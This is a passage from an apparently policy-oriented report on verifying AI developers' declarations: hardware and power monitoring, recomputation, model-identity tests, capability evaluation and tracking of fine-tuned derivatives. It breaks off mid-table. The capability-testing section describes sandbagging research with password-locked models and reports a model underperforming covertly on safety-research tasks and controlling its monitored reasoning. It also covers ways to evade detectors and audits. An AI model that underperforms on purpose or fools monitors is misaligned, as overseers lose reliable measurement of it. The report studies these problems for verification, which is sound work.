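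Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a 168-million-parameter model or trained it. A detector that had learned only from the permitted activities, idling and running the model, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods of training, even when Kimpson tried to disguise the training. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

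The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at a similar frequency each chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year. Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting its disguise to fool the detector. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of permitted work, and without them the detector can fail with no outward sign.

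These measurements can show that a known set of chips did no undeclared training. They reveal little about what data a declared run used, so a verifier would normally combine them with recomputation.

| Method | What the developer keeps or reveals | What it can establish | Measured overhead | Largest model shown | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recomputation | Checkpoints, data and code | The checked steps led to the declared weights | Up to 19% more time (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Research software |
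| Test for declared data | Checkpoints, data and code | Training used most of the declared data | From 1.3% of training compute | 1 billion | Research software |
| Attestation | A signed report; data can stay private | Which code the chip ran | Not established for training | Not established for training | On sale, but not secure enough for governments |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Sealed commitments | Each update followed the declared method | About 250 seconds a step at the largest size | 13 billion, one step | Research prototype |
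| Zero-knowledge proof of results | Sealed weights | The finished model's score on chosen text | 131 seconds at the largest size | 13 billion, main operations only | Research prototype |
| Network taps | The original traffic, on request | Declared work accounts for the traffic | Not established | None | Design and early pilots |
| Power sensing | Sample recordings of permitted work | Known chips did no hidden training | None on the chip | 168 million, one chip | Laboratory test |

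### The six layers and their lower limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods into six "layers" of verification. The first is security features built into AI chips. The second uses network taps and the third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power, both of which are separate from the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

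Each of the six layers is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still face the other five. In each layer, the verifier has to check that developers trained their declared models as claimed, that those models have the required properties, that every chip in known data centres is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

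Baker and colleagues limit the framework to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 90 days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, some 65 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter example needed. They argue that the largest projects carry distinctive risks and are large enough to oversee practically, while checking small ones could mean intruding on modest clusters and even home computers. Checking small projects would also require more precise methods, since a small violation can fall within the margin of error of a power meter or a random sample. They acknowledge that small-scale activity may also be dangerous.

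Shavit set a similar limit, and his figures show how quickly inspections become impractical as training runs get smaller. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run within a month of its end. They would need about 770 chip inspections a year to detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP, and 24,300 to detect one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, a run of 10^23 FLOP would require about 76,000. At Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, these inspections would take one inspector for the largest run and 76 for the smallest.

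### What changes for a small run

Shavit's numbers are for finding a run that the developer has hidden. A declared run gets easier to check as it gets smaller. By the rule of thumb, the smallest version of the protein model ESM3 took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 4,500 hours on one chip. A verifier with eight chips could repeat the entire run in just over three weeks, instead of checking only a sample. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, repeating the run would cost about $13,500.

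If training is exactly repeatable, re-running all of it can show that the developer did not use certain data. When the declared data and code reproduce the released weights exactly, undeclared pathogen data was not used in training, unless the developer constructed a false training history that produces the same weights. This is often what an authority most wants to know about a biological model, and checking samples of a much larger run could not show it with the same confidence.

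Researchers have also tested these methods on models close in size to those that small developers train. Liu and Sharma's 2-billion-parameter model is far smaller than a frontier system but larger than the open version of ESM3. Proofs of fine-tuning could already work for a laboratory that adapts a public model over a few thousand steps.

Recomputation also has limits that do not depend on size. It shows which files the developer trained on, but not where they came from. If a company distilled a competitor's model and labelled the outputs as its own writing, the re-run would succeed even though the entry for parent models was false. For a fine-tuned model, the re-run starts from the parent's weights, so it does not show how the parent acquired its abilities.

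The number of runs would also be a problem. The mixed declaration rule might produce around 400 filings. If sampled recomputation took 4,000 chip-hours for each, the authority would need 1.6 million chip-hours, or about 180 chips running all year. It would also need staff who could get 400 different training programs to work, including some written by students who have since left the laboratory. The authority could more realistically recompute only the filings it selects for a close audit.

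Many small developers will have no suitable records to check. They may have trained on gaming graphics cards or a university cluster, without secure firmware or sensors, and saved only the final weights. Shavit excludes such hardware on the grounds that policing personal computers would be ethically unacceptable. Even more recent proposals assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system of network taps and recomputation that rival states could add to existing data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the draft, describes data centres unknown to the verifier as an important problem but treats them as out of scope.

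### What works now and what a treaty would need

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. It covers ways to monitor chips and enforce rules as well as ways to verify training.

| Readiness | Examples from Ansari's survey | Possible use for a small declared model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection | Checking chip-hours and visiting a known site |
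| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location | Linking a run to a person and a place |
| Needs research | Operation counters on chips, secure attestation, proof of training | Confirming compute and data with less access to secrets |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Little |

The mechanisms that work now mostly record who has chips and how heavily they use them. According to Ansari, a treaty would most need on-chip counters that measure computation, cryptographic proof of training, and enforcement built into hardware, which are among the least developed mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years for enough of it to be in use. Ansari also argues that the security standard should be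 that tampering is detectable, as in nuclear inspections, because tamper-proof hardware is unattainable.

The United Nations' scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It lists the amount of compute and the origin of training data among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future. The two assessments are compatible if the developer cooperates. An inspector with access to invoices, files and staff can check a good deal today, whereas treaty verification has to work even if a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most methods needed years of research but that more access, such as physical inspections, could often substitute for the missing technology. MIRI's updated overview, *Summary*, adds that some of the tools would be excessive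 for domestic regulation, because companies are usually less willing than states to break the law.

Two pilots are testing parts of these systems on real equipment. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo hopes the system can be used to check, among other claims, that a data centre is only running models, not training them, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson used.

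Lucid Computing, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute plans the attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. One target is to estimate compute from power use to within 10 per cent. An estimate that imprecise could not settle a case like the earlier example, in which the declared figure was 4 per cent below the threshold.

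The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It also reports that Amodo, in its own review of the field, rated work on securing recomputation servers and installing network taps as behind schedule, and found that nobody had started adversarial testing of recomputation. Sixteen chips are far too few to represent a frontier data centre, but many small developers train on clusters of about that size. A reliable system at this scale could therefore help a domestic authority well before it was ready for a treaty.

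### Developers who want to be checked

All of these methods work best when the developer wants to prove that its declaration is true. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system one controls from checking one that somebody else operates, where the verifier sees only what the operator chooses to signal. A cooperative developer can narrow that difference by giving the verifier access and preparing evidence in advance. Lawfare points out that customers are less likely to buy AI products they cannot trust, so the developer may have commercial reasons to cooperate.

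Suppose two start-ups each release a protein model and declare that it was trained without restricted pathogen data. The first saved its checkpoints, published their hashes during training and used repeatable settings, so an auditor can repeat the run and confirm the declaration. The second trained another model on restricted data and keeps that model on its own machines. Its declaration about the released model is accurate and would pass the same audit. The auditor would have to learn of the unreleased model from another source, such as chip records or an employee.

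Some developers fall between these cases and will cheat only if they expect not to be caught. Shavit assumes this kind of opponent, and it probably describes most companies tempted to understate their compute. Even a modest chance of recomputation may deter them, particularly if the authority treats refusal to cooperate as suspicious.

An authority could therefore ask every declarant to save checkpoints at set intervals during training, record the order of the data and the random settings, and send the authority a hash of these records as training proceeds. These steps are inexpensive, and the hashes reveal nothing about the model. The developer would hand over the records themselves only if selected for an audit. A small laboratory that had already trained a sensitive model without keeping records could train it again on a monitored cloud service and release the new version instead. Retraining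 a model the size of the smallest ESM3 would take a few thousand chip-hours.

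## Testing what a declared model can do

A verifier can learn little about what a finished model can do from evidence of how the developer trained it. A developer may declare that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company network without human help. To test that claim, a verifier must get access to the model, confirm that it is the one in the declaration, run suitable tests, and try to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The claim is false if the model succeeds even once, but repeated failures don't prove it true, because the tests may have missed the ability.

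### Three kinds of access

A verifier can download an open-weight model's files, compare their hash with the declared one and run the model on its own machines. To test a closed model, the verifier needs the developer's cooperation.

The quickest option is to send questions through the developer's online interface, but the developer can read the questions, and the answers come from whatever model and filters it has put behind that interface. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, with leading closed American models. They tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An authority that used only the public interface would have measured the safeguards along with the model.

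A verifier working on the developer's premises can hash the weights, turn off the filters, fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity. But the developer owns the machines, so it could record the test questions and train its next model on them.

An auditor can test a model in a sealed environment without seeing the developer's weights or showing the developer the test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built one using a trusted execution environment, as in attestation of training. After the environment attests to its software, the developer sends encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and scoring code. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to hashes of the weights and the test. If the developer also serves the model from such an environment, customers can check that they are using the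 audited version.

The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a test of general knowledge it scored 51.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to compressed weights and a lower limit on how much text the model could take in. The prototype was about 100 times slower, at 1.84 tokens a second, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

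The prototype is adequate for a few hundred short questions, but a simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens, which would take the prototype more than 20 months and cost $5,800. The environment also releases only an overall score, so the auditor cannot read the answers for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Both sides must also trust the hardware vendor. Secure chips may not withstand an attack by a state, but this matters less here because few small developers could mount such an attack.

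| Access | What the verifier can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online interface | Ask questions and run automated tests | The developer sees the questions and controls which model answers |
| Weights on the developer's premises | Check the hash, remove filters, fine-tune | The developer could copy the tests |
| Sealed environment | Run an agreed test without either side seeing the other's material | Slow, limited to smaller models, and reveals only a score |

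### Checking which model is answering

A verifier with only interface access cannot compute a hash of the model and has to identify it from its answers. Asking the model what it is is not enough. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave only their family name and developer, and that a hidden instruction could often make a model identify itself as another company's.

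*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The verifier sends 25 prompts, about ten times each, to a trusted copy of the model and to the service. For each prompt, it compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, plus the average count for two answers from the service, minus twice the average count for one answer from each. This is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

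Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, while answers from different sources match in 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. For identical models it would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is unusually high, the verifier repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce a value of 6 or more, the verifier concludes that the models differ.

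Gao and colleagues measured a test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, and found a median of 77.4 per cent against models with compressed weights or watermarked outputs. The test always detected a swap for a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent. It also had a more than 50 per cent chance of detecting that an 8-billion-parameter model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. When they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, it flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1.

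However, Cai and colleagues later found that the test detected compressed weights in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. A dishonest service could also send only some requests to a substitute model, or recognise the test prompts and answer those with the genuine one.

Honest services also differ, because each chooses its own hidden instructions and its own settings for how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the earlier test to tolerate these differences, but the adjusted test had no power to detect a service that replaced 10 per cent of its answers. *API-TAIL* instead measures how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model, corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain very unusual. With 200 requests, it detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent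 of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services. An audit cost less than $0.16 and took two to eight minutes on one chip. In one test setting, though, it never detected 10 per cent substitution when the replacement answers came from the previous release of the claimed model.

*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, but Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed only the model's text output for the test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They asked models to choose from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Five questions, asked 50 times each, produced the correct verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The test reliably detects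 when a model has been replaced with a different one, but a change of settings can also trigger it.

All these tests require trustworthy reference answers. For a closed model, the verifier could collect them during a visit to the developer, after checking the hash, and later compare them with answers from the public service. A cooperative developer could make the comparison much stricter by sharing the random seed behind each answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this makes the model's output almost fully predictable.

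### What a failed attempt shows

For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institutes used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It gives partial credit for progress on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading American models gained full control on 20 of the flaws.

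The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, there was about a 35 per cent chance that ten attempts would all fail, and about a 59 per cent chance that five would. A verifier who stopped after five failures could easily have accepted a false declaration.

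A verifier would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. The institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the list prices that Miao and colleagues give for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, 29 full-length attempts would cost between about $4,000 and $13,000, depending on how much of the text the model reads and how much it writes.

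More attempts reduce the role of luck but don't correct a poor set-up. The UK institute said its tests might slightly underestimate open-weight models because it had not tuned the set-up for them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The network test also could not show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, an attacker with better supporting software might succeed with the same model.

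A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, so an authority should not accept a statement that a model "cannot" attack a network. It could instead ask the developer to declare that the model failed 29 attempts at a named test, and to state the tools, number of tokens and amount of fine-tuning used. The verifier can repeat that test, but the developer would have to supply it along with the score because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check.

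Developers can also overstate what their models do. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5 than like the newer models DeepSeek had compared it with. Developers usually want customers to see high scores, but they have an incentive to report low ones when a high score would bring regulatory duties.

### Drawing out hidden ability

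A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should tamper with open-weight models before judging their risks, since users can do the same. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to deal with because the model appears to be trying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading answers, trying different prompts and examining the models'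 internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and mistook all three normal models for sandbagging ones.

The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to accuse a developer of lying, but for an authority that wants to know what a model can do, recovering the ability matters more than proving that someone hid it.

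Fine-tuning worked only when the training example came from the same kind of test. To check for a dangerous ability, the verifier may therefore need a correct solution to a dangerous task, and training on that solution could make the model more dangerous. The verifier should do this work on machines with no outside connection and destroy the altered weights afterwards. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons.

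Some of the most advanced models can hide their abilities without special training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that the model writes before answering, and GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra also underperformed without being told to. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and 16 per cent when it looked like research to make models more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where the model's reasoning stated an intention to hold back. The gap almost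 disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case in which the reasoning contained an ethical doubt. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse.

Tests of dangerous abilities could plausibly prompt the same doubts, although these tests were not of that kind. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought its tests of GPT-6 Astra had lost much of their value for this reason. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own account, according to which GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of this awareness.

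Smaller models are less likely to work out on their own that they should underperform, but a developer can train them to do it. Taylor and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule, which is below the EU's upper threshold. A verifier can present the same task both as a test and as ordinary work, compare the scores, and then fine-tune the model. A large gap between the scores would justify a closer look, but matching low scores would still be only a lower bound on what the model can do.

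### Models that design proteins

Biological design models need different tests because most do not answer questions. ESM3, for example, returns a chain of amino acids or three-dimensional coordinates, which the verifier has to score.

Predictions are the easier outputs to score. Suppose a laboratory has measured how well 200 variants of a protein bind to an antibody. The verifier asks the model to rank the variants and calculates how closely its ranking agrees with the measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The verifier should also score an older, simpler method, since a model that only matches that method adds little to what an attacker can already do. The developer must not have trained the model on these measurements, or its score will be too high.

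Testing takes little computation. Running the 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3 once on each of 100,000 variants of a 300-amino-acid protein would take about 8 × 10^16 operations, assuming two operations per parameter per amino acid. One data-centre chip would finish in less than four minutes. New laboratory measurements would take far more time and money.

Designs are harder to score because a new protein has no existing measurements. Another model can predict whether the design would fold properly, but it may share the first model's errors. The alternative is to make the protein. Qureshi and colleagues describe how ESM3's developers did this with a fluorescent protein, a safe way to show that a model can design something that works.

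Making and testing dangerous designs creates the hazard that Halstead warned about. To test directly whether a model can make a virus better at evading immunity, a laboratory would have to build the viruses the model suggests. Isolated viral proteins, which cannot replicate, are a safer substitute, as are past measurements that the developer did not use. Both leave some doubt about how a whole virus would behave. The verifier should also keep the model's best-scoring mutations secret and publish only the overall result.

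A model can also score poorly because the developer left some data out of its training. Fine-tuning on viral data may supply the missing ability, as with Evo 2, so an authority testing an open-weight biological model should repeat the test after such fine-tuning on an isolated machine. For models that run on the developer's servers, such as the larger versions of ESM3, the authority also needs access without the safety filter.

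### How many models an authority could test

The second team in Taylor and colleagues' experiment spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each, not counting time spent preparing its methods. The models all came with a ready-made set of tests. An authority would also have to arrange access, set up unfamiliar software, run specialist tests and give the developer a chance to respond. A reasonable guess for a close examination is 200 person-hours per model.

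Ten evaluators who each work 1,600 hours a year have 16,000 hours in total. A mixed declaration rule might produce roughly 400 filings, and a two-day basic screening of each would take 6,400 hours. The remaining 9,600 hours would be enough to examine 48 models closely, at 200 hours each. Examining all 400 closely would take 50 evaluators, more than the European Commission's evaluation unit had in late July 2026.

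## Keeping declarations current through copying, fine-tuning and open release

A declaration and its attached test results describe one set of weights on one date. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers knows when the weights change and can amend the declaration. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can copy, compress, retrain and combine them without telling anyone. The authority then has to decide which of the resulting models need their own declarations.

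### What happens to a filing after release

Suppose a company declares an open-weight programming model and files its training history, test scores and a hash of the weights. Others might then use the model in any of these ways.

| Change | What someone does | What happens to the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Uploads the same file to another site | Everything still holds except the list of download sites |
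| Compressed version | Stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | The training history holds, but the hash no longer matches and scores may fall a little |
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data | The history is incomplete, and the test scores and safeguards may be wrong |
| Merge | Averages or splices the weights of several models | The new model has several parents, and nobody has tested the combination |
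| Distilled model | Trains a different model on the declared model's outputs | The filing does not describe the new model's weights at all, though its abilities may be similar |

LoRA fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small file of added weights that a user loads alongside the original model. The original model's hash still matches the declaration, but with the adapter loaded, the model can behave very differently from the one the verifier tested.

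### How many derivatives there are

In August 2026, Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories (pages that each hold a model's files), up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that the number of models had nearly doubled in 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common starting point for derivative models. Hugging Face hosted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models, according to its August report as quoted by Constellation Research. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. If each one needed a declaration, two days of uploads would require about 400 filings, roughly as many as a mixed declaration rule might produce in total.

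Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026). The company may be including other download sites or using a broader definition. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and excludes files that users have merely converted to run on their own computers. It identifies derivatives from a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, so it misses any derivative whose uploader leaves the tag blank.

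In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the same kind of tag to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were compressed versions and only two had offspring of their own. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

Excluding merges, they also found 191,072 fine-tunes with a named parent. About 21 per cent of these had a parent that was itself a fine-tune, and about 6 per cent were at least three steps from the base model. An authority that registered only the first round of changes would miss later rounds.

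Few of these models have many users. According to The AI Wire, 85.6 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. Derivatives still make up a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent, models with continued pre-training for 16 per cent and compressed models for 4 per cent. An authority could limit its attention to popular derivatives, but a rarely downloaded model could still be misused, because an attacker needs to download it only once.

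### When an altered model needs a new declaration

The simplest trigger is the amount of compute the modifier added. Modifiers can calculate it before they start, and a verifier can check it the same way as the original figure. But many of the changes that matter most for misuse take very little compute.

A trigger based on capability would be closer to what the authority wants to know. The rule could require a new declaration when a derivative passes a named test that its parent failed, or beats the parent's score by more than a stated margin. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model over a weekend is unlikely to pay for 29 attempts at a simulated network attack, and a modifier who doesn't run the test wouldn't have to file.

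An authority could also require a declaration from anyone who removes a model's safeguards. Removing them costs little, but people usually do it deliberately, so they would know that the rule applies. For open-weight models, the new declaration would often add little, because a careful verifier will already have tested the original model without its safeguards. The requirement would be more useful when a company offers a model to the public as a service and switches off its filters, since the earlier tests may have covered only the filtered service.

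A change in how the developer releases the model is the easiest event to define. A developer might use a model internally, then sell access to it, and a year later publish the weights. The weights may be identical throughout, but each step gives more people access, and the developer cannot reverse the last one. Because the developer chooses when to take each step, a regulator can reasonably require it to update its filing in advance.

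Exact copies and compressed versions should not need full declarations under any of these rules. The authority could instead add their hashes to the parent model's entry.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a change as significant when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider must then produce documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but only for the modification.

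The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed figure would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

Many modifiers do not know how much compute went into training the original model. If they cannot be expected to know and cannot estimate it, they use a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

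Suppose a small company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of attack code. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8, or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/800 of the lower of the two fixed figures. The work would take about 29 chip-hours and cost less than $100 at $3 per chip-hour. If the company knows that the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and therefore used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50,000 times what the company used. In either case the fine-tuning does not meet the criterion, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

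In this example, a modifier who cannot estimate the original compute and uses the fallback reaches the threshold after training the model on about 79 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for one who can estimate it. Developers that keep their training compute secret may therefore make the duty apply to their customers after much less training.

The guidelines also do not specify whether successive changes to a model should be added together. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is itself a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llemma's training after Llama 2 covered 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's training budget. If two unconnected developers had each done half of this training, neither would have reached a third of that budget, but together they would have exceeded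 it.

When the European Commission assesses whether a merged model has passed 10^25 FLOP, it counts the compute behind all the weights that went into the merge. Merging two separately trained models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Yet averaging the weights takes almost no compute, so the person who did it would not become a provider under the one-third criterion. If both models were fine-tunes of the same base, the authority would also have to decide whether to count the base model's compute once or twice.

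The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. The Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that releases an improved version has to update its documentation but not necessarily send it to anyone. In both cases, the AI Office may not learn of the change.

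### Abilities restored by fine-tuning

Some developers of biological models leave sensitive data out of training to limit what their models can do. Fine-tuning can restore some of the missing ability. After researchers fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting immune escape.

This result shows that a declaration can be accurate at release and misleading a few months later, so an authority should not assume that gaps in an open-weight model's training data will limit it permanently. The result concerned prediction, however, and does not show that fine-tuning can restore every missing ability or enable a model to design a working virus. Whoever fine-tunes the model also needs suitable data and enough skill to use it.

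A declaration requirement triggered by training data would cover fine-tuning if it applied to people who modify models as well as to the original developers. Anyone who fine-tuned a biological model on data from either of the two most sensitive of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would then have to file a declaration, however short the training run.

### Tracing an altered model to its parent

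People who modify a model may omit the original model from their declaration or name the wrong one. An altered copy has a different hash from the original, so the verifier has to look for similarities that remain after the changes.

Zhu and colleagues developed a test based on the order of a model's internal units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned model is usually still most similar to unit 17 in its parent. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the paired positions agree. If the two models began from different random weights, the positions agree only by chance.

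The test gives a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

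Such small p-values are useful when a verifier has many candidates to check. If it compared one new upload with 400 declared models and counted any p-value below 1 per cent as a match, it would expect about four false matches. With a cutoff of one in a billion, it would expect almost none and would still have caught every related pair in this experiment.

A dishonest modifier can defeat this test by shuffling the units and adjusting the connections between them, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that resists shuffling. In many language models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model working properly. The second version pairs the units once using each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way,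 so it doesn't affect whether they agree.

This version also works on models with different designs. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It separated the same 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, although it lacks the simpler test's mathematical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues then tried to evade this version by retraining each of a model's 32 layers from scratch, one at a time, and it still found the relationship. They did not claim to have tried every possible way to evade it.

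A match shows that two models are related, but they could be parent and child or two descendants of a third model. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses the direction of descent, and its experiments include 36 fine-tunes of models that generate or interpret images. Release dates can also help, unless a developer kept the parent private.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such traces survive when another company releases a derivative under its own name. The study covered Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which Nvidia built on Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. It used Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' weights, and a method from the company VAIL, which compares their behaviour. Cisco's catalogue held 184 models and VAIL's held 1,159.

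For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in the catalogue and calculated what share of them belonged to the Qwen family. If the Nemotron model had no connection to Qwen, that share should be about the same as Qwen's share of the whole catalogue.

| Weights that Nvidia started from | Qwen share of 15 nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of 100 nearest models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
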